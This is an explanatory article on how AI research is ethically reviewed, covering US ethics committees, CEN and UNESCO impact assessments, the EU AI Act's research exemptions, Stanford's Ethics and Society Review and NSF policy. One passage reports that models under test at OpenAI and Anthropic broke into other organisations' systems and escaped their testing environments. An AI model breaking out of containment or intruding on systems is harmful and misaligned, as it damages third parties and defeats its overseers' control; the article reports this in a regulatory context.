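# Post-hoc and continuous ethical impact assessment in AI research projects

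## Who reviews the ethics of AI research, and when

Ethical impact assessment is a structured procedure for identifying a project's possible harms, judging them and deciding what to change. Research on artificial intelligence (AI) can harm the people who take part in a study or whose data it uses, as well as people who never heard of the study but are later affected by a system that came out of it. Different reviewers look for these harms at very different stages. Committees at universities and hospitals approve studies on people before they start, some funders examine a proposal's risks before awarding money, conferences ask reviewers to flag ethical concerns in finished papers, and a few projects include an ethicist on the team. Much of the debate about reviewing AI research is over which stage is best for review, and following it requires knowing what a project has already decided by each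 stage.

### What a project decides at each stage

A hypothetical university group wants to train a model on hospital records to predict which patients will be readmitted within thirty days of discharge. A model here is a program that learns its rules from patterns in past data instead of having a programmer write them. The example follows the usual order of work.

An AI research project may become unfair to some people as soon as researchers choose what to predict, before anyone has opened a record. For example, readmission within thirty days, a seemingly neutral measure of illness, counts only the patients who came back, so someone who got worse at home and couldn't travel is recorded as a success.

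Next the group applies for funding, and the proposal commits it to a partner hospital, a timetable, a staff list and a result. If the budget leaves out a nurse's time or meetings with patients, paying for them in the second year means taking money from something else.

Next, the group chooses its data. It picks the hospitals, the years and the fields of the record, and decides how to strip out names and what to do about patients whose records are sparse. During the experiments it chooses a type of model, the score that counts as success, and the groups of patients for whom it will check accuracy separately. That last choice is easy to skip, but a model with a good overall score can still do badly for some patients, such as those who need an interpreter.

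At publication, researchers decide what to claim and how much of the method to disclose. At release, they decide whether to share the code, the data or the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and whether a hospital may use the model on patients. Release is the hardest step to undo because nobody can recall files that others have copied.

Real projects return to earlier stages, for example when a disappointing experiment sends researchers to find more data. The end of a stage is therefore better understood as the point where a choice becomes hard to change, not where it becomes final. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) argue in *ESR* that ethical reflection should happen before researchers "ossify any decisions in stakeholders, models, data, or evaluation strategy".

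### Research ethics committees

A research ethics committee is a body that must approve certain research before it starts. Americans call theirs an institutional review board, or IRB.

The American system of research ethics review grew out of the abuse of research subjects. *The Belmont Report*, which the US Department of Health and Human Services keeps online, traces modern codes to the Nuremberg trials, where the Nuremberg code was drafted to set standards for judging doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. In the United States, researchers in the Tuskegee study observed untreated syphilis in disadvantaged rural black men and withheld effective treatment long after it was generally available, so as not to interrupt the project. In July 1974 the National Research Act created a commission to identify the principles that should govern research on people. Its members met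 for four days in February 1976 at the Smithsonian's Belmont Conference Center, deliberated monthly over nearly four years, and published their report on April 18, 1979.

The commission settled on three principles and tied each to a practical requirement. Respect for persons requires informed consent. Beneficence, the duty to avoid harm and do good, requires weighing risks against benefits. Justice requires scrutiny of how researchers choose subjects, because poor ward patients had long carried the burdens of research while private patients enjoyed the results.

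HHS and the Food and Drug Administration revised their regulations on this basis in 1981. In 1991, 15 federal departments and agencies adopted a shared text, the Common Rule, which covers the research they conduct or fund. Twenty agencies intend to follow the revised version, which took effect in July 2018.

HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) sets out how the committees work. Each has at least five members, including one scientist, one non-scientist and one person with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest in a project may not review it. The committee can approve a study, require changes before approving it, or reject it. If it rejects a study, it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond. It can also suspend or terminate an approval. eCFR's *Title 45*, the government's continuously updated edition of the regulations,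 still listed this power in June 2026. The committee considers whether the risks to subjects are as low as sound design allows and reasonable relative to the expected benefits, whether selection is fair, and whether the plans for consent and privacy are adequate. It is not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying what the researchers learn.

The hospital project counts as research on human subjects if its records are identifiable, even if nobody on the team ever meets a patient, because the rule gives a medical record as its example of private information. The project may still be exempt from full review, since the exemptions cover secondary research, which reuses information gathered for another purpose. One exemption applies if the investigators record the data in a form that doesn't readily identify anyone and don't try to contact or re-identify patients. Another applies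 if federal health-privacy rules already govern the use of the data.

If no exemption applies, researchers must report proposed changes to the committee and wait for approval before making them, except to remove an immediate hazard to a subject. The committee also normally reviews the study at least once a year, but unless it decides otherwise, this yearly review ends once only data analysis remains. That makes sense for a drug trial, because the patients' part in it is over by then, but when researchers train a model on records, data analysis is nearly the whole project.

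It is hard to know how much AI research passes through an ethics committee. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) used a language model to analyze the proceedings of two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI, from 2021 to 2023. Roughly 9% of the papers involved collecting new data from people. Of those, about 26% reported independent ethical review (54% at NeurIPS and 10% at AAAI). These figures count only reported reviews, so some of the papers that didn't mention one may well have had approval. The difference between the conferences may also be due as much to what each tells authors to report as to how the authors behaved. The hospital project wouldn't be counted, since it only reuses old records.

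### The steps of an ethical impact assessment

An ethics committee mainly protects the people a study directly affects. Ethical impact assessment also covers the technology and its later uses, and it has a fairly settled method. The method comes from SATORI, a 45-month project with 17 partners from 13 countries, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) published the result in 2017 as a workshop agreement, *Ethics assessment for research and innovation*, and confirmed it in June 2023. Interested parties draft and approve such agreements, which do not have the standing of an official European standard.

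The process has six steps. The first is a threshold analysis, which determines whether the project raises ethical issues serious enough to need an assessment. Someone at the institution or on the team answers a short questionnaire while writing the proposal, scoring each item from 1 to 5. The first two items concern health care and personal data, so the hospital project would score on both. Later items cover rights, social justice, the environment, military use and misuse. If the result is "no issues", an independent body should check it, which seems wise because a member of the team may have filled in the form.

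A project that crosses the threshold needs a plan covering who will do the assessment, how big it will be and what it will cost. CEN suggests spending 1% to 10% of the project's budget, with a ceiling of 20%. The size depends on how many ethically significant uses the team can identify and how severe the risks look. Three or four uses, at least one of them rated 3 or 4, call for a medium-scale assessment with a full-time leader and stakeholder consultation. A project with a single use rated 5 fits none of the three sizes, and the independent reviewer of the plan is probably the right person to decide what it needs.

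To identify impacts, the team first reads what others found in similar projects. It then uses foresight methods, which are organised ways of imagining future uses, from asking a few experts to writing full scenarios. CEN wants this work to begin when the project does, so that the findings can still influence it.

Evaluation means judging how likely and how important each impact is, and where values conflict. Suppose the hospital group must keep patients' ethnicity on file to test whether its model is fair to ethnic minorities, but doing so gives patients less privacy. CEN's rules of thumb for such conflicts include putting fundamental values first, choosing the lesser violation, and negotiating with the people affected. The most useful is to redesign the situation so that the conflict goes away. CEN's example is a security camera that blocks identifying details from its operators. The hospital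 group could likewise keep ethnicity in a separate file that only the person running the fairness test can open.

Remedies follow the evaluation. Some are design interventions, which change the project itself, and others are recommendations to organisations, regulators or politicians, who may ignore them. CEN's overview assigns design interventions only to medium and large assessments, so a small assessment can end in recommendations to others without changing the research.

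Review and audit is listed as the last of the six steps, but it runs alongside the others. An outside assessor agrees on milestones with the team at the start, meets the team along the way, and can give an opinion on whether the assessment should continue. In a publicly funded project, that opinion may be binding.

A second procedure, UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), is specific to AI. It puts into practice a recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO's 193 member states adopted in 2021. UNESCO wrote the assessment mainly for officials who buy AI systems, though developers can use it too. It opens with scoping questions, such as whether something other than an algorithm would do the job and whether the system could be adapted for mass surveillance. The team then works through the recommendation's principles one at a time, including safety, fairness and privacy, and rates each possible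 harm by its severity, the number of people affected, its duration, how far it could be repaired, and its likelihood.

UNESCO's separate ratings improve on CEN's threshold questionnaire, which combines likelihood and severity into one number. On a single scale, a rare death and a frequent nuisance can both score 3. Under UNESCO's scheme, a death caused by the model wrongly marking a patient as safe gets the lowest rating for how easily it can be repaired, while an unnecessary phone call from a nurse gets the highest, however often it happens.

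UNESCO calls its ethical impact assessment form a "living document" that teams should start in the design phase and revisit at regular intervals after the system goes into use. An official buying a finished product can't complete the design-phase part, so UNESCO advises sending those questions to the supplier, who by then has made most of the choices.

### Two meanings of "post-hoc"

Critics often call ethics review post-hoc, which can mean two things. The review may come after the research is over, as when a conference reviewer reads a finished paper, or after the choice it concerns has been made, even if the research is still under way.

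Suppose the group applies to its ethics committee in March for permission to extract records in May. There are no data, model or paper yet, and the committee can still influence which fields are extracted and how names are hidden, so its review of the data is up-front. Its review of the prediction target is post-hoc, because the group chose the target the summer before and its grant promises the funder a readmission model. If a committee member points out that readmission misses the patients who couldn't come back, the researchers can agree with her and still keep the target, because changing it now would mean renegotiating the grant.

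The Common Rule does little to prevent this. In the 2018 version, HHS dropped the requirement that the committee review the grant application, so a committee can first see a project after the funder has agreed to pay for a particular design. Even CEN's threshold analysis, done while the team is writing the proposal, happens after someone has chosen the research problem.

Whether a review is post-hoc depends on which choice is being reviewed. A conference reviewer comes too late to affect the hospital group's data or training, but may be in time to influence the release of the weights if the group hasn't already posted them. For anyone who wants review to change research, post-hoc review is best understood as review that comes after the design choices it concerns.

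### Four positions on timing

Proposals for better timing fall into four broad groups. The first is to finish the review before the work starts or the money arrives. At Stanford, for example, Bernstein and colleagues run a board that researchers must satisfy before a major AI programme releases their grants. The second is to leave review to conferences and journals, and its supporters argue that only a finished paper shows what the researchers actually built. Supporters of the third, continuous assessment, want review to last throughout the research, often with an ethicist or social scientist on the team, because harms come to light along the way. The fourth is to require projects to pass an assessment at fixed points or triggers, such as the first use of identifiable records or the release of weights, before they may continue.

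## Why ethics review of AI research comes late or not at all

All four positions assume that somebody reviews the project, but often nobody does. Bernstein and colleagues report that most AI research at Stanford goes ahead without review by the university's ethics committee. The law explains part of this, and the rest comes from researchers' habits, the state of the committees, and the few opportunities institutions have to withhold something a project needs.

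### What the Common Rule leaves out

The Common Rule applies to the hospital project only because the project uses identifiable records. If the hospital removes the identifying details before handing the records over, the project can fall outside the rule, regardless of how the model later affects patients. The 1981 text, which the National Academies' *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language* reproduces, already had this limit, since it required a living person about whom a researcher obtains information.

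The word "about" narrows the rule further. Bernstein and colleagues explain that boards like Stanford's don't treat a study as human subjects research if it is about an algorithm rather than human behaviour. Two committees could therefore classify the hospital project differently, one as a study of patients and the other as a study of a prediction method that uses their records.

Even when a board reviews a project, the rule against weighing long-range effects makes it set aside many of the harms for which people criticise AI. The Code of Federal Regulations gives effects on public policy as an example of such effects. If a committee member foresees that hospitals will use the readmission model to avoid admitting patients who look expensive, she can mention it but isn't supposed to count it against the study. Under the same passage, the board may count the importance of the expected knowledge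 in the study's favour, so it can weigh the possible benefits of better predictions for future patients but not the possible harms to them.

A decent argument for the restriction is that, without it, a board that disliked the likely political consequences of a study on, say, the minimum wage could block the study by calling those consequences a risk. SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary on research protections, accepts that worries about boards overreaching are legitimate. But in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* it recommends that boards try to reduce risks to living people whom the research is likely to expose to harm, even if they are not subjects. The recommendation, which is only advice, would help a woman whose illness appears in her brother's patient records, but it would do much less for someone a hospital turns away five years later because of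 a model built on the findings.

### The research exemptions in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose, but it doesn't set up ethics review, and two exemptions in Article 2 exclude most research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Data protection law still applies in both cases.

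Recital 25 of the EU AI Act, part of the preamble that explains the law's aims, justifies the research exemptions by the freedom of science. It says researchers should follow recognised ethical and professional standards, but it does not make anyone responsible for checking whether they do.

A European version of the hospital group could therefore choose its target, data and type of model without any duty under the Act, then acquire duties by publishing. The position paper *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) argues that releasing a model or system alongside a paper may void the research exemptions and bring legal liability. A separate exemption covers free and open-source systems, but not high-risk ones, and a model that guides hospital care could well be high-risk. The position paper's main concern is that researchers will stop sharing their models. The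 duties would also come too late to improve the research much, because by then the team would have little left to decide except whether to release the model.

It is less clear how much of a company's work the exemptions cover. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, reads Article 2(6) as covering only what a developer builds and uses solely for science. The Act contrasts scientific research with product-oriented research but defines neither, so Pistillo borrows definitions from EU chemicals law. There, scientific research means work under controlled conditions on less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research can run in a pilot plant or at full scale. By analogy, training a model to misbehave in the laboratory to study its misbehaviour would count as science, but improving a company's next commercial model would not.

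On Pistillo's reading, Article 2(8) no longer exempts a company once it uses a model internally, because "putting into service" includes a developer's own use. The Act's duties could then apply months earlier. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. But the Act's definition refers to own use in the Union, so a model used only by engineers in California may fall outside it, and Pistillo treats the question as open.

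In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' systems, and regulators had to consider whether the EU's AI Act covers such internal use. The European Commission told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that internal use such as this testing might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green politician who helped negotiate the Act, responded that this did not give companies legal certainty.

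Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told the broadcaster Euronews that the EU AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to development and testing, and that it was a stretch to call an escaped agent "put into service". An anonymous Commission official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but can do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both remarks. The Act's wording seems to support Scannell, because an escape doesn't supply anything to anyone, and "testing in real world conditions" sounds like something a developer arranges on purpose. The Commission's reading fits the law's purpose better, since it is hard to believe that legislators protecting the freedom of science meant to exempt a break-in.

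The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has held enforcement powers since August 2026 and has sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office's first requests to leading developers asked, among other things, whether their models run in environments they can't break out of. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) wrote on 6 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were still assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

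Stanciuc summarises a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission argues this and wins, developers will have a legal reason to assess a dangerous test before they run it. According to the anonymous official, however, the law would apply to a test only after something had got out.

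### Habits and incentives

These laws don't stop research teams from considering harm voluntarily. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) examines whether researchers do this, using interviews with 20 computer scientists at ten research-intensive North American universities. Half were professors and half were doctoral students or postdocs, and nine worked mainly in AI or related areas. Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes and covered the unintended consequences of the participant's research, including whether, when and how the participant considered them.

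All 20 respondents said it was important to consider the consequences of their research, but none did so proactively. Ten said they didn't spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none. They considered consequences when a form required it, such as a grant's impact statement, an ethics committee application or a conference's ethics statement. Otherwise the subject came up by chance, when a colleague raised a doubt in a meeting.

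One student described a supervisor who rejected an idea because people could misuse it, so "None" may be slightly too strong. The general finding is still believable, since people interviewed about ethics have more reason to exaggerate their diligence than to hide it. But the sample was small and hand-picked, so it can't show how common the habit is across computer science. The interviews also took place before the paper came out in April 2023, so they can't show whether the habit has changed since.

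Eighteen of the 20 researchers had seen their own work produce unintended consequences after testing or release, and 13 described how this affected later decisions. One put a prototype demonstration online, expecting few people to try it. It received more than a million adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a system fail, and the researcher spent nights debugging it and then issued a public disclaimer. Another changed research topics after reading Reddit comments on a project video. An earlier review might have raised the problems that both researchers learned about from the public after their systems were built.

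The interviews also help explain why researchers who care about harm leave others to assess it. Some trusted the ethics committee to catch any problem, although under the Common Rule committees are supposed to disregard many of the harms these researchers had in mind. Others reasoned that research meant to do good was unlikely to do harm. Many thought their work was at too early a stage to matter, but none could say at what stage it would. Doctoral students assumed their supervisors had already screened a project, while several professors assumed courses had taught students to handle ethical problems.

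Do and colleagues identify two main barriers: researchers have no formal method for anticipating consequences, and academic life rewards speed and publication. One participant saw impact statements as a formality that people complete to get published and advance their careers. Another pointed out that applicants describe their impact positively because they want the grant. This is a serious weakness in a system that relies on forms, because a grant application is one of the few occasions on which researchers have to write about harm, and admitting to any could cost them funding.

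Even a team that wants to do better may have little information to guide it. Some interviewees searched earlier papers for problems that other groups had run into, but often found nothing because those groups hadn't written them up.

### Committees without the time, the expertise or the rules

Members of research ethics committees often work unpaid and may lack the time or training to review an AI proposal properly, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022). The report draws on workshops held in May 2021 with 42 people from public and private research institutions, and on eight expert interviews. The committees' principles come from medicine, where a researcher deals directly with a patient, but an AI researcher may know a person only as a row in a dataset that somebody else collected. When several institutions share a project, each may send it to its own committee,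 and the committees may apply different standards.

These committees also tend to review a project only once, before the work starts, though the harms of AI research may appear only later. There may be little time to catch them. The institute points out that less than a year passed between the first research on generating images from text, in 2020 and 2021, and the first commercial products.

Several notorious projects passed institutional review, including image-recognition systems that supposedly detect homosexuality or criminality. The reviewers' limited remit may explain these approvals as much as their ignorance of AI does. A committee that checked how researchers stored the photographs and whether anyone could identify the people in them may have done exactly what its rules required, in which case training its members in AI would not have been enough to change the outcome.

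The institute's evidence is more than five years old and came from people with an interest in the subject. It shows what kinds of difficulty committees face, but not how many committees face them. The institute's proposed remedies include paying for staff time and outside experts, and adding committee members who understand the communities a study may affect.

Better-trained committees would still need rules that send them the right projects. In *Pushing the Limits*, Gold and Purves (2026) examine the environmental harm from research that uses a lot of computing, which committees can easily miss. They looked for the ethics policies of the 24 research-intensive British universities in the Russell Group and found 22. Thirteen of these mention the environment, but policies typically don't specify how much harm should trigger a review. A team can therefore train a very large model without any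 review of its electricity use if nothing else about the project, such as human data, brings it before a committee.

Eleven of the universities Gold and Purves surveyed mention the environment in their misconduct policies. Gold and Purves object that this puts punishment before guidance and may shift responsibility from the institution to the individual researcher. Their survey is small and covers only public university websites, so some universities may give their staff better guidance internally.

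They propose four yes-or-no questions for deciding which projects need review:

- Does the project need specialist hardware, such as the graphics chips that train most AI models?
- Does it use cloud computing for scale or convenience?
- Do its algorithms need more computing power or storage than ordinary desktop software?
- Does it rely on services that use any of these, such as a large language model?

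A single yes answer would send the project to the committee. Gold and Purves avoid a numerical threshold because projects just above and just below any cutoff hardly differ. Their example of such a threshold is in the EU AI Act, which counts a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

The questions are clear, unlike the policies they would replace, but they cover far too many projects. Almost every AI researcher would answer yes to at least one, and so would a historian who asks a chatbot to sort old letters. Gold and Purves warn that researchers may ignore criteria they find unrealistic, and they would let each university adjust the questions. A committee of volunteers could not read all those applications carefully, so universities that adopted the questions unchanged would probably turn review into a formality.

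### Where an institution can say no

Ethics review also depends on reviewers having something to withhold, such as funding or publication. Bernstein and colleagues attached their board to a grant programme because they see funding as "a rare moment of institutional leverage". Conferences and journals can refuse to publish, but only once the research is over. Between funding and publication, an academic team whose work falls outside the Common Rule may not need anyone's permission to continue. This fits Do and colleagues' finding that the people they interviewed thought about consequences mostly when seeking money, approval or publication.

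As a result, the times when someone can insist on a change often don't coincide with the times when a change is easy to make. The hospital group picks its prediction target before it applies for a grant, and picks the patient groups for its accuracy checks during the experiments. No funder or editor can object at either point. Review through funding also misses researchers who have other sources of money, so a Stanford professor who pays for the same project another way never has to deal with the board.

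Companies are even harder to reach, because they can pay for their own research and needn't publish it. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could tie review to other scarce resources, such as internships or new staff positions. That might work where managers want it to, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether it did. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that many company committees keep their procedures and decisions private to protect trade secrets, and make outside experts sign strict non-disclosure agreements.

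That leaves the law, and the EU's law applies mainly at the point of sale. California's Senate Bill 53 goes a little further. As Pistillo notes, it requires large developers of the most advanced models to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using those models internally. The duty applies before any customer sees the model, but it covers only catastrophic risks, so a company could still build a readmission model that served some patients badly without having to assess it under that provision.

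## The case for review before the work begins

The main advantage of reviewing a project before it starts is that objections are easy to act on then. If the hospital group hears while drafting its grant proposal that readmission is a poor measure of illness, it can rewrite a page. Two years later, acting on the same advice would require new data, new experiments and probably another grant.

Requiring review at the start can also reach every project. Checklists and drop-in advice sessions mostly attract researchers who already worry about harm, so Bernstein and colleagues wanted an obligation instead. A compulsory form would make even researchers who wait to be prompted, like those Do and colleagues interviewed, consider consequences at least once.

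Up-front reviewers are also usually independent. They didn't have the idea, they won't be authors of the paper, and they lose nothing if the design changes. The same is true of conference reviewers, but they see the design only after the researchers have used it.

Finally, researchers learn before hiring anyone whether they may go ahead and on what conditions, and they have those conditions in writing if a dispute arises later. A team that takes informal ethical advice for three years may never know whether it has done enough.

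### Oxford's defence of existing committees

Universities already have bodies that review research before it begins, and some people think AI research should simply go to them. Oxford's central research ethics committee, which sets policy for the subcommittees that read applications, began reviewing its approach to AI in 2023. In March 2024 it helped run a half-day workshop for committee members and researchers, including computer scientists, clinicians, lawyers and philosophers. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) describes what the participants concluded.

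They generally agreed that research ethics committees are a good basis for overseeing AI research and that AI doesn't need an ethics regime of its own. Participants in studies that use AI are entitled to the same protection as those in any other study, and investigators have the same responsibilities, so principles such as justice and respect for autonomy still apply.

The participants also discussed a reason to treat AI as exceptional. When a system learns from data and produces results its makers can't explain, it may be unclear who is responsible for them. Some participants replied that researchers accept this responsibility when they decide to use AI. That seems right for a research project, which has a named investigator who could have chosen another method.

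Some participants were more worried about committees being too strict. Oxford's committees sort applications by risk. The secretariat and the chair often handle low-risk ones alone, while high-risk ones go to the full committee, which takes longer and asks more. Because AI is new, a committee might treat every project that mentions it as high-risk. The participants thought a project to develop a diagnostic tool might deserve full review, but a project that uses AI to help turn its findings into artwork probably wouldn't. Under Gold and Purves's four proposed screening questions, the artwork project would also go to a committee if it used a large language model.

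The workshop led to recommendations for improving the existing system, including training for committee members, criteria for telling high-risk from low-risk AI research, and a trial of rolling review. The university has been setting up a panel of specialist advisers and a register of AI studies.

This is informed opinion from people who mostly work inside the system they were judging. The four researchers the organisers asked to open the discussion had all applied for ethics approval before. Knight, Shibani and Vincent (2024) offer more direct evidence in *Ethical AI governance*. They analysed one institution's ethics applications for AI-related research and concluded that existing committees can effectively support the consideration of ethical issues. But their evidence covers only projects that reach a committee.

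The Oxford participants also raised the wider environmental and social harms of research but found it hard to turn either into a recommendation for ethics committees. They suggested that bodies attached to funders and data banks might be better placed to deal with these harms. Stanford had been running such a body since 2020.

### How Stanford's Ethics and Society Review works

The Ethics and Society Review (ESR) is a faculty panel that looks at the possible effects of research on society. Its founders drew on an ethics programme that Microsoft Research set up in 2013, which considers effects on communities as well as individuals. They partnered with the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which awards a few large grants to teams and many smaller seed grants. HAI agreed not to release the money until the researchers had completed the ESR's process.

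Applicants begin with a statement, usually about a page long, to go with their proposal. In it they describe the project's risks to the society it is aimed at, to groups within that society, and to the rest of the world. They then state principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain which of their own design decisions put the principles into practice. For example, if a healthcare algorithm might work badly for Black patients, the principle might be that researchers should audit all such algorithms for under-represented groups, and the design decision would be to collect the data for an audit.

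The founders added the second part after seeing early statements in which researchers named a risk, then argued it was unlikely. A later version of the instructions, Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, asks for a description, a principle and a design commitment for each risk. It also asks applicants to consider what happens once a company outside their control commercialises the work.

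HAI then does its normal merit review and forwards only the proposals it wants to fund, so the panel doesn't spend time on projects that won't go ahead. At least two panellists read each proposal, one who knows its broad field and another who brings a different perspective, so a historian might read a medical project alongside a doctor. In the first year, the panellists came from nine departments.

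Each panellist scores the proposal from 1 (no concern) to 5 (very concerned) and comments on the risks, the strategies for reducing them and whether those strategies appear in the research design. The researchers see the comments but not the score, which the chairs use to decide what the panel should discuss. This makes the feedback a little less clear, and some researchers told interviewers that they couldn't tell how serious the panel thought a problem was.

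The panel then meets to discuss the projects that caused the most concern. It decides which to recommend for funding and which need a response from the researchers first. The panellists read each response, and the chairs reply. If emails aren't bringing the two sides closer to agreement, they meet. The first comments are anonymous and the chairs handle the later exchanges, so that panellists don't damage their relations with colleagues.

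According to the website of Stanford University's Ethics & Society Review (ESR), the exchange takes one to two weeks. The researchers' replies, including any promises, become addenda to the original statement. The ESR then sends its recommendation to HAI, which releases the funds. HAI makes the final decision, and its executive leadership settles any disagreement the researchers and the panel can't resolve.

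In the first year, the panel asked all six teams with large proposals and ten of the 35 seed-grant teams to respond. Three of those ten had to respond more than once. The ESR eventually supported all 41 proposals, which could mean either that the coaching worked or that the panel was too lenient. At least one panellist wanted to veto several projects. Stanford tells applicants that the ESR aims to be "a coach, not a reviewer", although the founders admit that academics on the panel tend to slip into reviewing.

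### How it differs from an institutional review board

Bernstein and colleagues set the two procedures side by side. The main differences are these:

| | Institutional review board | Ethics and Society Review |
|---|---|---|
| Risks it considers | Risks to the people in the study | Risks to society, to groups within it and to the world |
| What has to wait | Collecting data and paying participants | Release of the grant |
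| What researchers submit | The procedures and materials that participants will meet | The goal, the people affected, the broad design and the plan for reducing harm |
| When researchers apply | At regular deadlines, often monthly | With the grant proposal |
| If the plan changes | Researchers must amend the protocol, which also expires after a fixed period | The founders planned a yearly check through the grant report |

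If the hospital group applied to HAI for funding and its records identified patients, both the IRB and the ESR would review the project. The IRB would ask who can open the records and whether the patients should have consented. The ESR would ask what hospitals might do with the predictions. It could also question the choice to predict readmission before HAI committed any money, though the merit reviewers would already have approved a project built around that choice.

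Dividing the work this way may leave a gap. Stanford tells applicants to leave risks to participants, including data privacy, out of their ESR statements because the IRB will deal with them. But the IRB may never review the project if the hospital removes the identifying details from the records, and someone could still try to identify the patients by combining the records with other data. The panel can raise this risk anyway, and in the first year panellists sometimes commented on IRB matters. But the instructions discourage researchers from raising it themselves.

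### The AI tutoring project

One of the large proposals the panel reviewed came from six faculty members in computer science, education and psychology who wanted to build a new generation of AI tutoring systems and test them online and in schools.

The panel first asked whether schools would use the research to justify replacing teachers. The researchers had written that their tools would multiply what teachers could do, and would teach without a human only where none was available. The panel asked what in the design would make the system more useful as a teacher's assistant than as a substitute. The team cited research that ranks teaching among the jobs AI is least likely to displace, and promised to design its systems assuming that a teacher is in the room with the student.

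The panel also asked whose data the system would learn from, since a tutor trained mostly on well-off students might help mainly students like them. The team put a member who specialises in inclusive education for marginalised communities in charge of this work. The team also promised to test whether the system still worked when moved from one group of students to another.

The third question was about what the system would learn to do. The researchers planned to optimise for long-term engagement, so the software would try different approaches and repeat those that kept students learning. Suppose an hour of tutoring raises a confident student's chance of finishing a course by ten percentage points and a struggling student's by three. A system rewarded for the number of students who finish will spend its hours on the confident ones. The students it neglects will often be poorer, because poorer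 students drop out more. The team replied that solving this problem was one of the aims of the research, and promised to work with experts in educational equity throughout.

The panel accepted these answers and passed the proposal. The promise about teachers is the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether the software assumes that a teacher is present. But it binds only this team, so a company that copied the method could drop the teacher. The promise to test the system on different groups is also fairly concrete. The reply to the third question is the weakest, because it commits the team to consulting people about a problem that nobody had yet solved. That may be as much as anyone could fairly ask before the research began, but the panel still approved the project without knowing whether the system would neglect struggling students.

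### Growth since the first year

In a November 2024 letter to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), ESR and HAI scholars reported that the ESR had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million in AI-related grants (Stanford HAI, 2024). That is a respectable total for a small operation, but it averages roughly 30 to 40 proposals a year, about the same as in the first year. The founders had hoped to spread the process to other fields and universities. They thought that handling 100 or 400 proposals would require staff or postdoctoral researchers to sort them first, which might halve the number that faculty had to read.

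The ESR was still running in 2026. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for proposals offering about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each, requires a one-page ESR statement. HAI lists the ESR's recommendations among its selection criteria, as it did in the *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants*, so the review has become a routine part of applying for these grants.

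### What the National Science Foundation did

The ESR covers only the grant programmes that agree to use it. A national funder could apply the same idea much more widely. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress gave NSF 24 months from 9 August 2022 to change its instructions so that applicants address any applicable ethical and societal considerations before the agency makes an award.

The section, now in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, is less strict than Stanford's procedure. Applicants may describe "readily foreseeable or quantifiable risks to society" and a plan for reducing them, or they may assert that no foreseeable implications are apparent. NSF's director must evaluate these statements but decides how much they affect the award. Early ESR applicants played down the risks they named, so many NSF applicants would probably choose the assertion.

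The deadline passed without the change. Eighteen days later, on 27 August 2024, NSF published its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* (2024), which asked the public how to carry out the section. Its seven questions covered, among other things, which research worried people, how to weigh risks against benefits, and how NSF could change its instructions and its merit review. NSF extended the deadline for replies by about a month, to 13 December, and said it would use them at its discretion to inform future programmes.

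Stanford HAI's letter replied to this request. It recommended building on the Broader Impacts statement, an existing part of the application in which researchers explain how their work could benefit society. NSF could ask them to explain there how it could also do harm, then add one or two reviewers with suitable expertise to its existing panels, which the letter suggests may take less time than setting up a separate board. Reviewers would consider the project's potential for harm, whether it had a way of detecting harm, and whether the team was qualified to reduce it.

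FASEB (2024), a federation of American biological and biomedical societies, was more cautious, recommending that NSF look to strategies other science agencies already use and make sure that training in responsible research covers these concerns. Training is cheaper than review, and researchers would resist it less. But it doesn't lead anyone to examine individual projects, so the hospital group could complete the training and still choose the same target.

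NSF doesn't appear to have made the change Congress required. It had planned a new guide for applicants, but put it off in December 2025 because the government was rewriting its general rules on grants. In the meantime it issued the 16 revisions listed in NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025). Several carry out other sections of the same Act, on foreign funding, research security and Confucius Institutes, but NSF doesn't ask applicants about harm to society in any of them. One revision allows a member of NSF's own staff to be one of the two reviewers that a full proposal normally needs. This makes it easier to review proposals with fewer outsiders, whereas Stanford had suggested adding some. A further notice that took effect in January 2026 mainly changes the rules on reporting and public access to results, according to the University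 of Utah's *NSF PAPPG 24-1 Supplements*.

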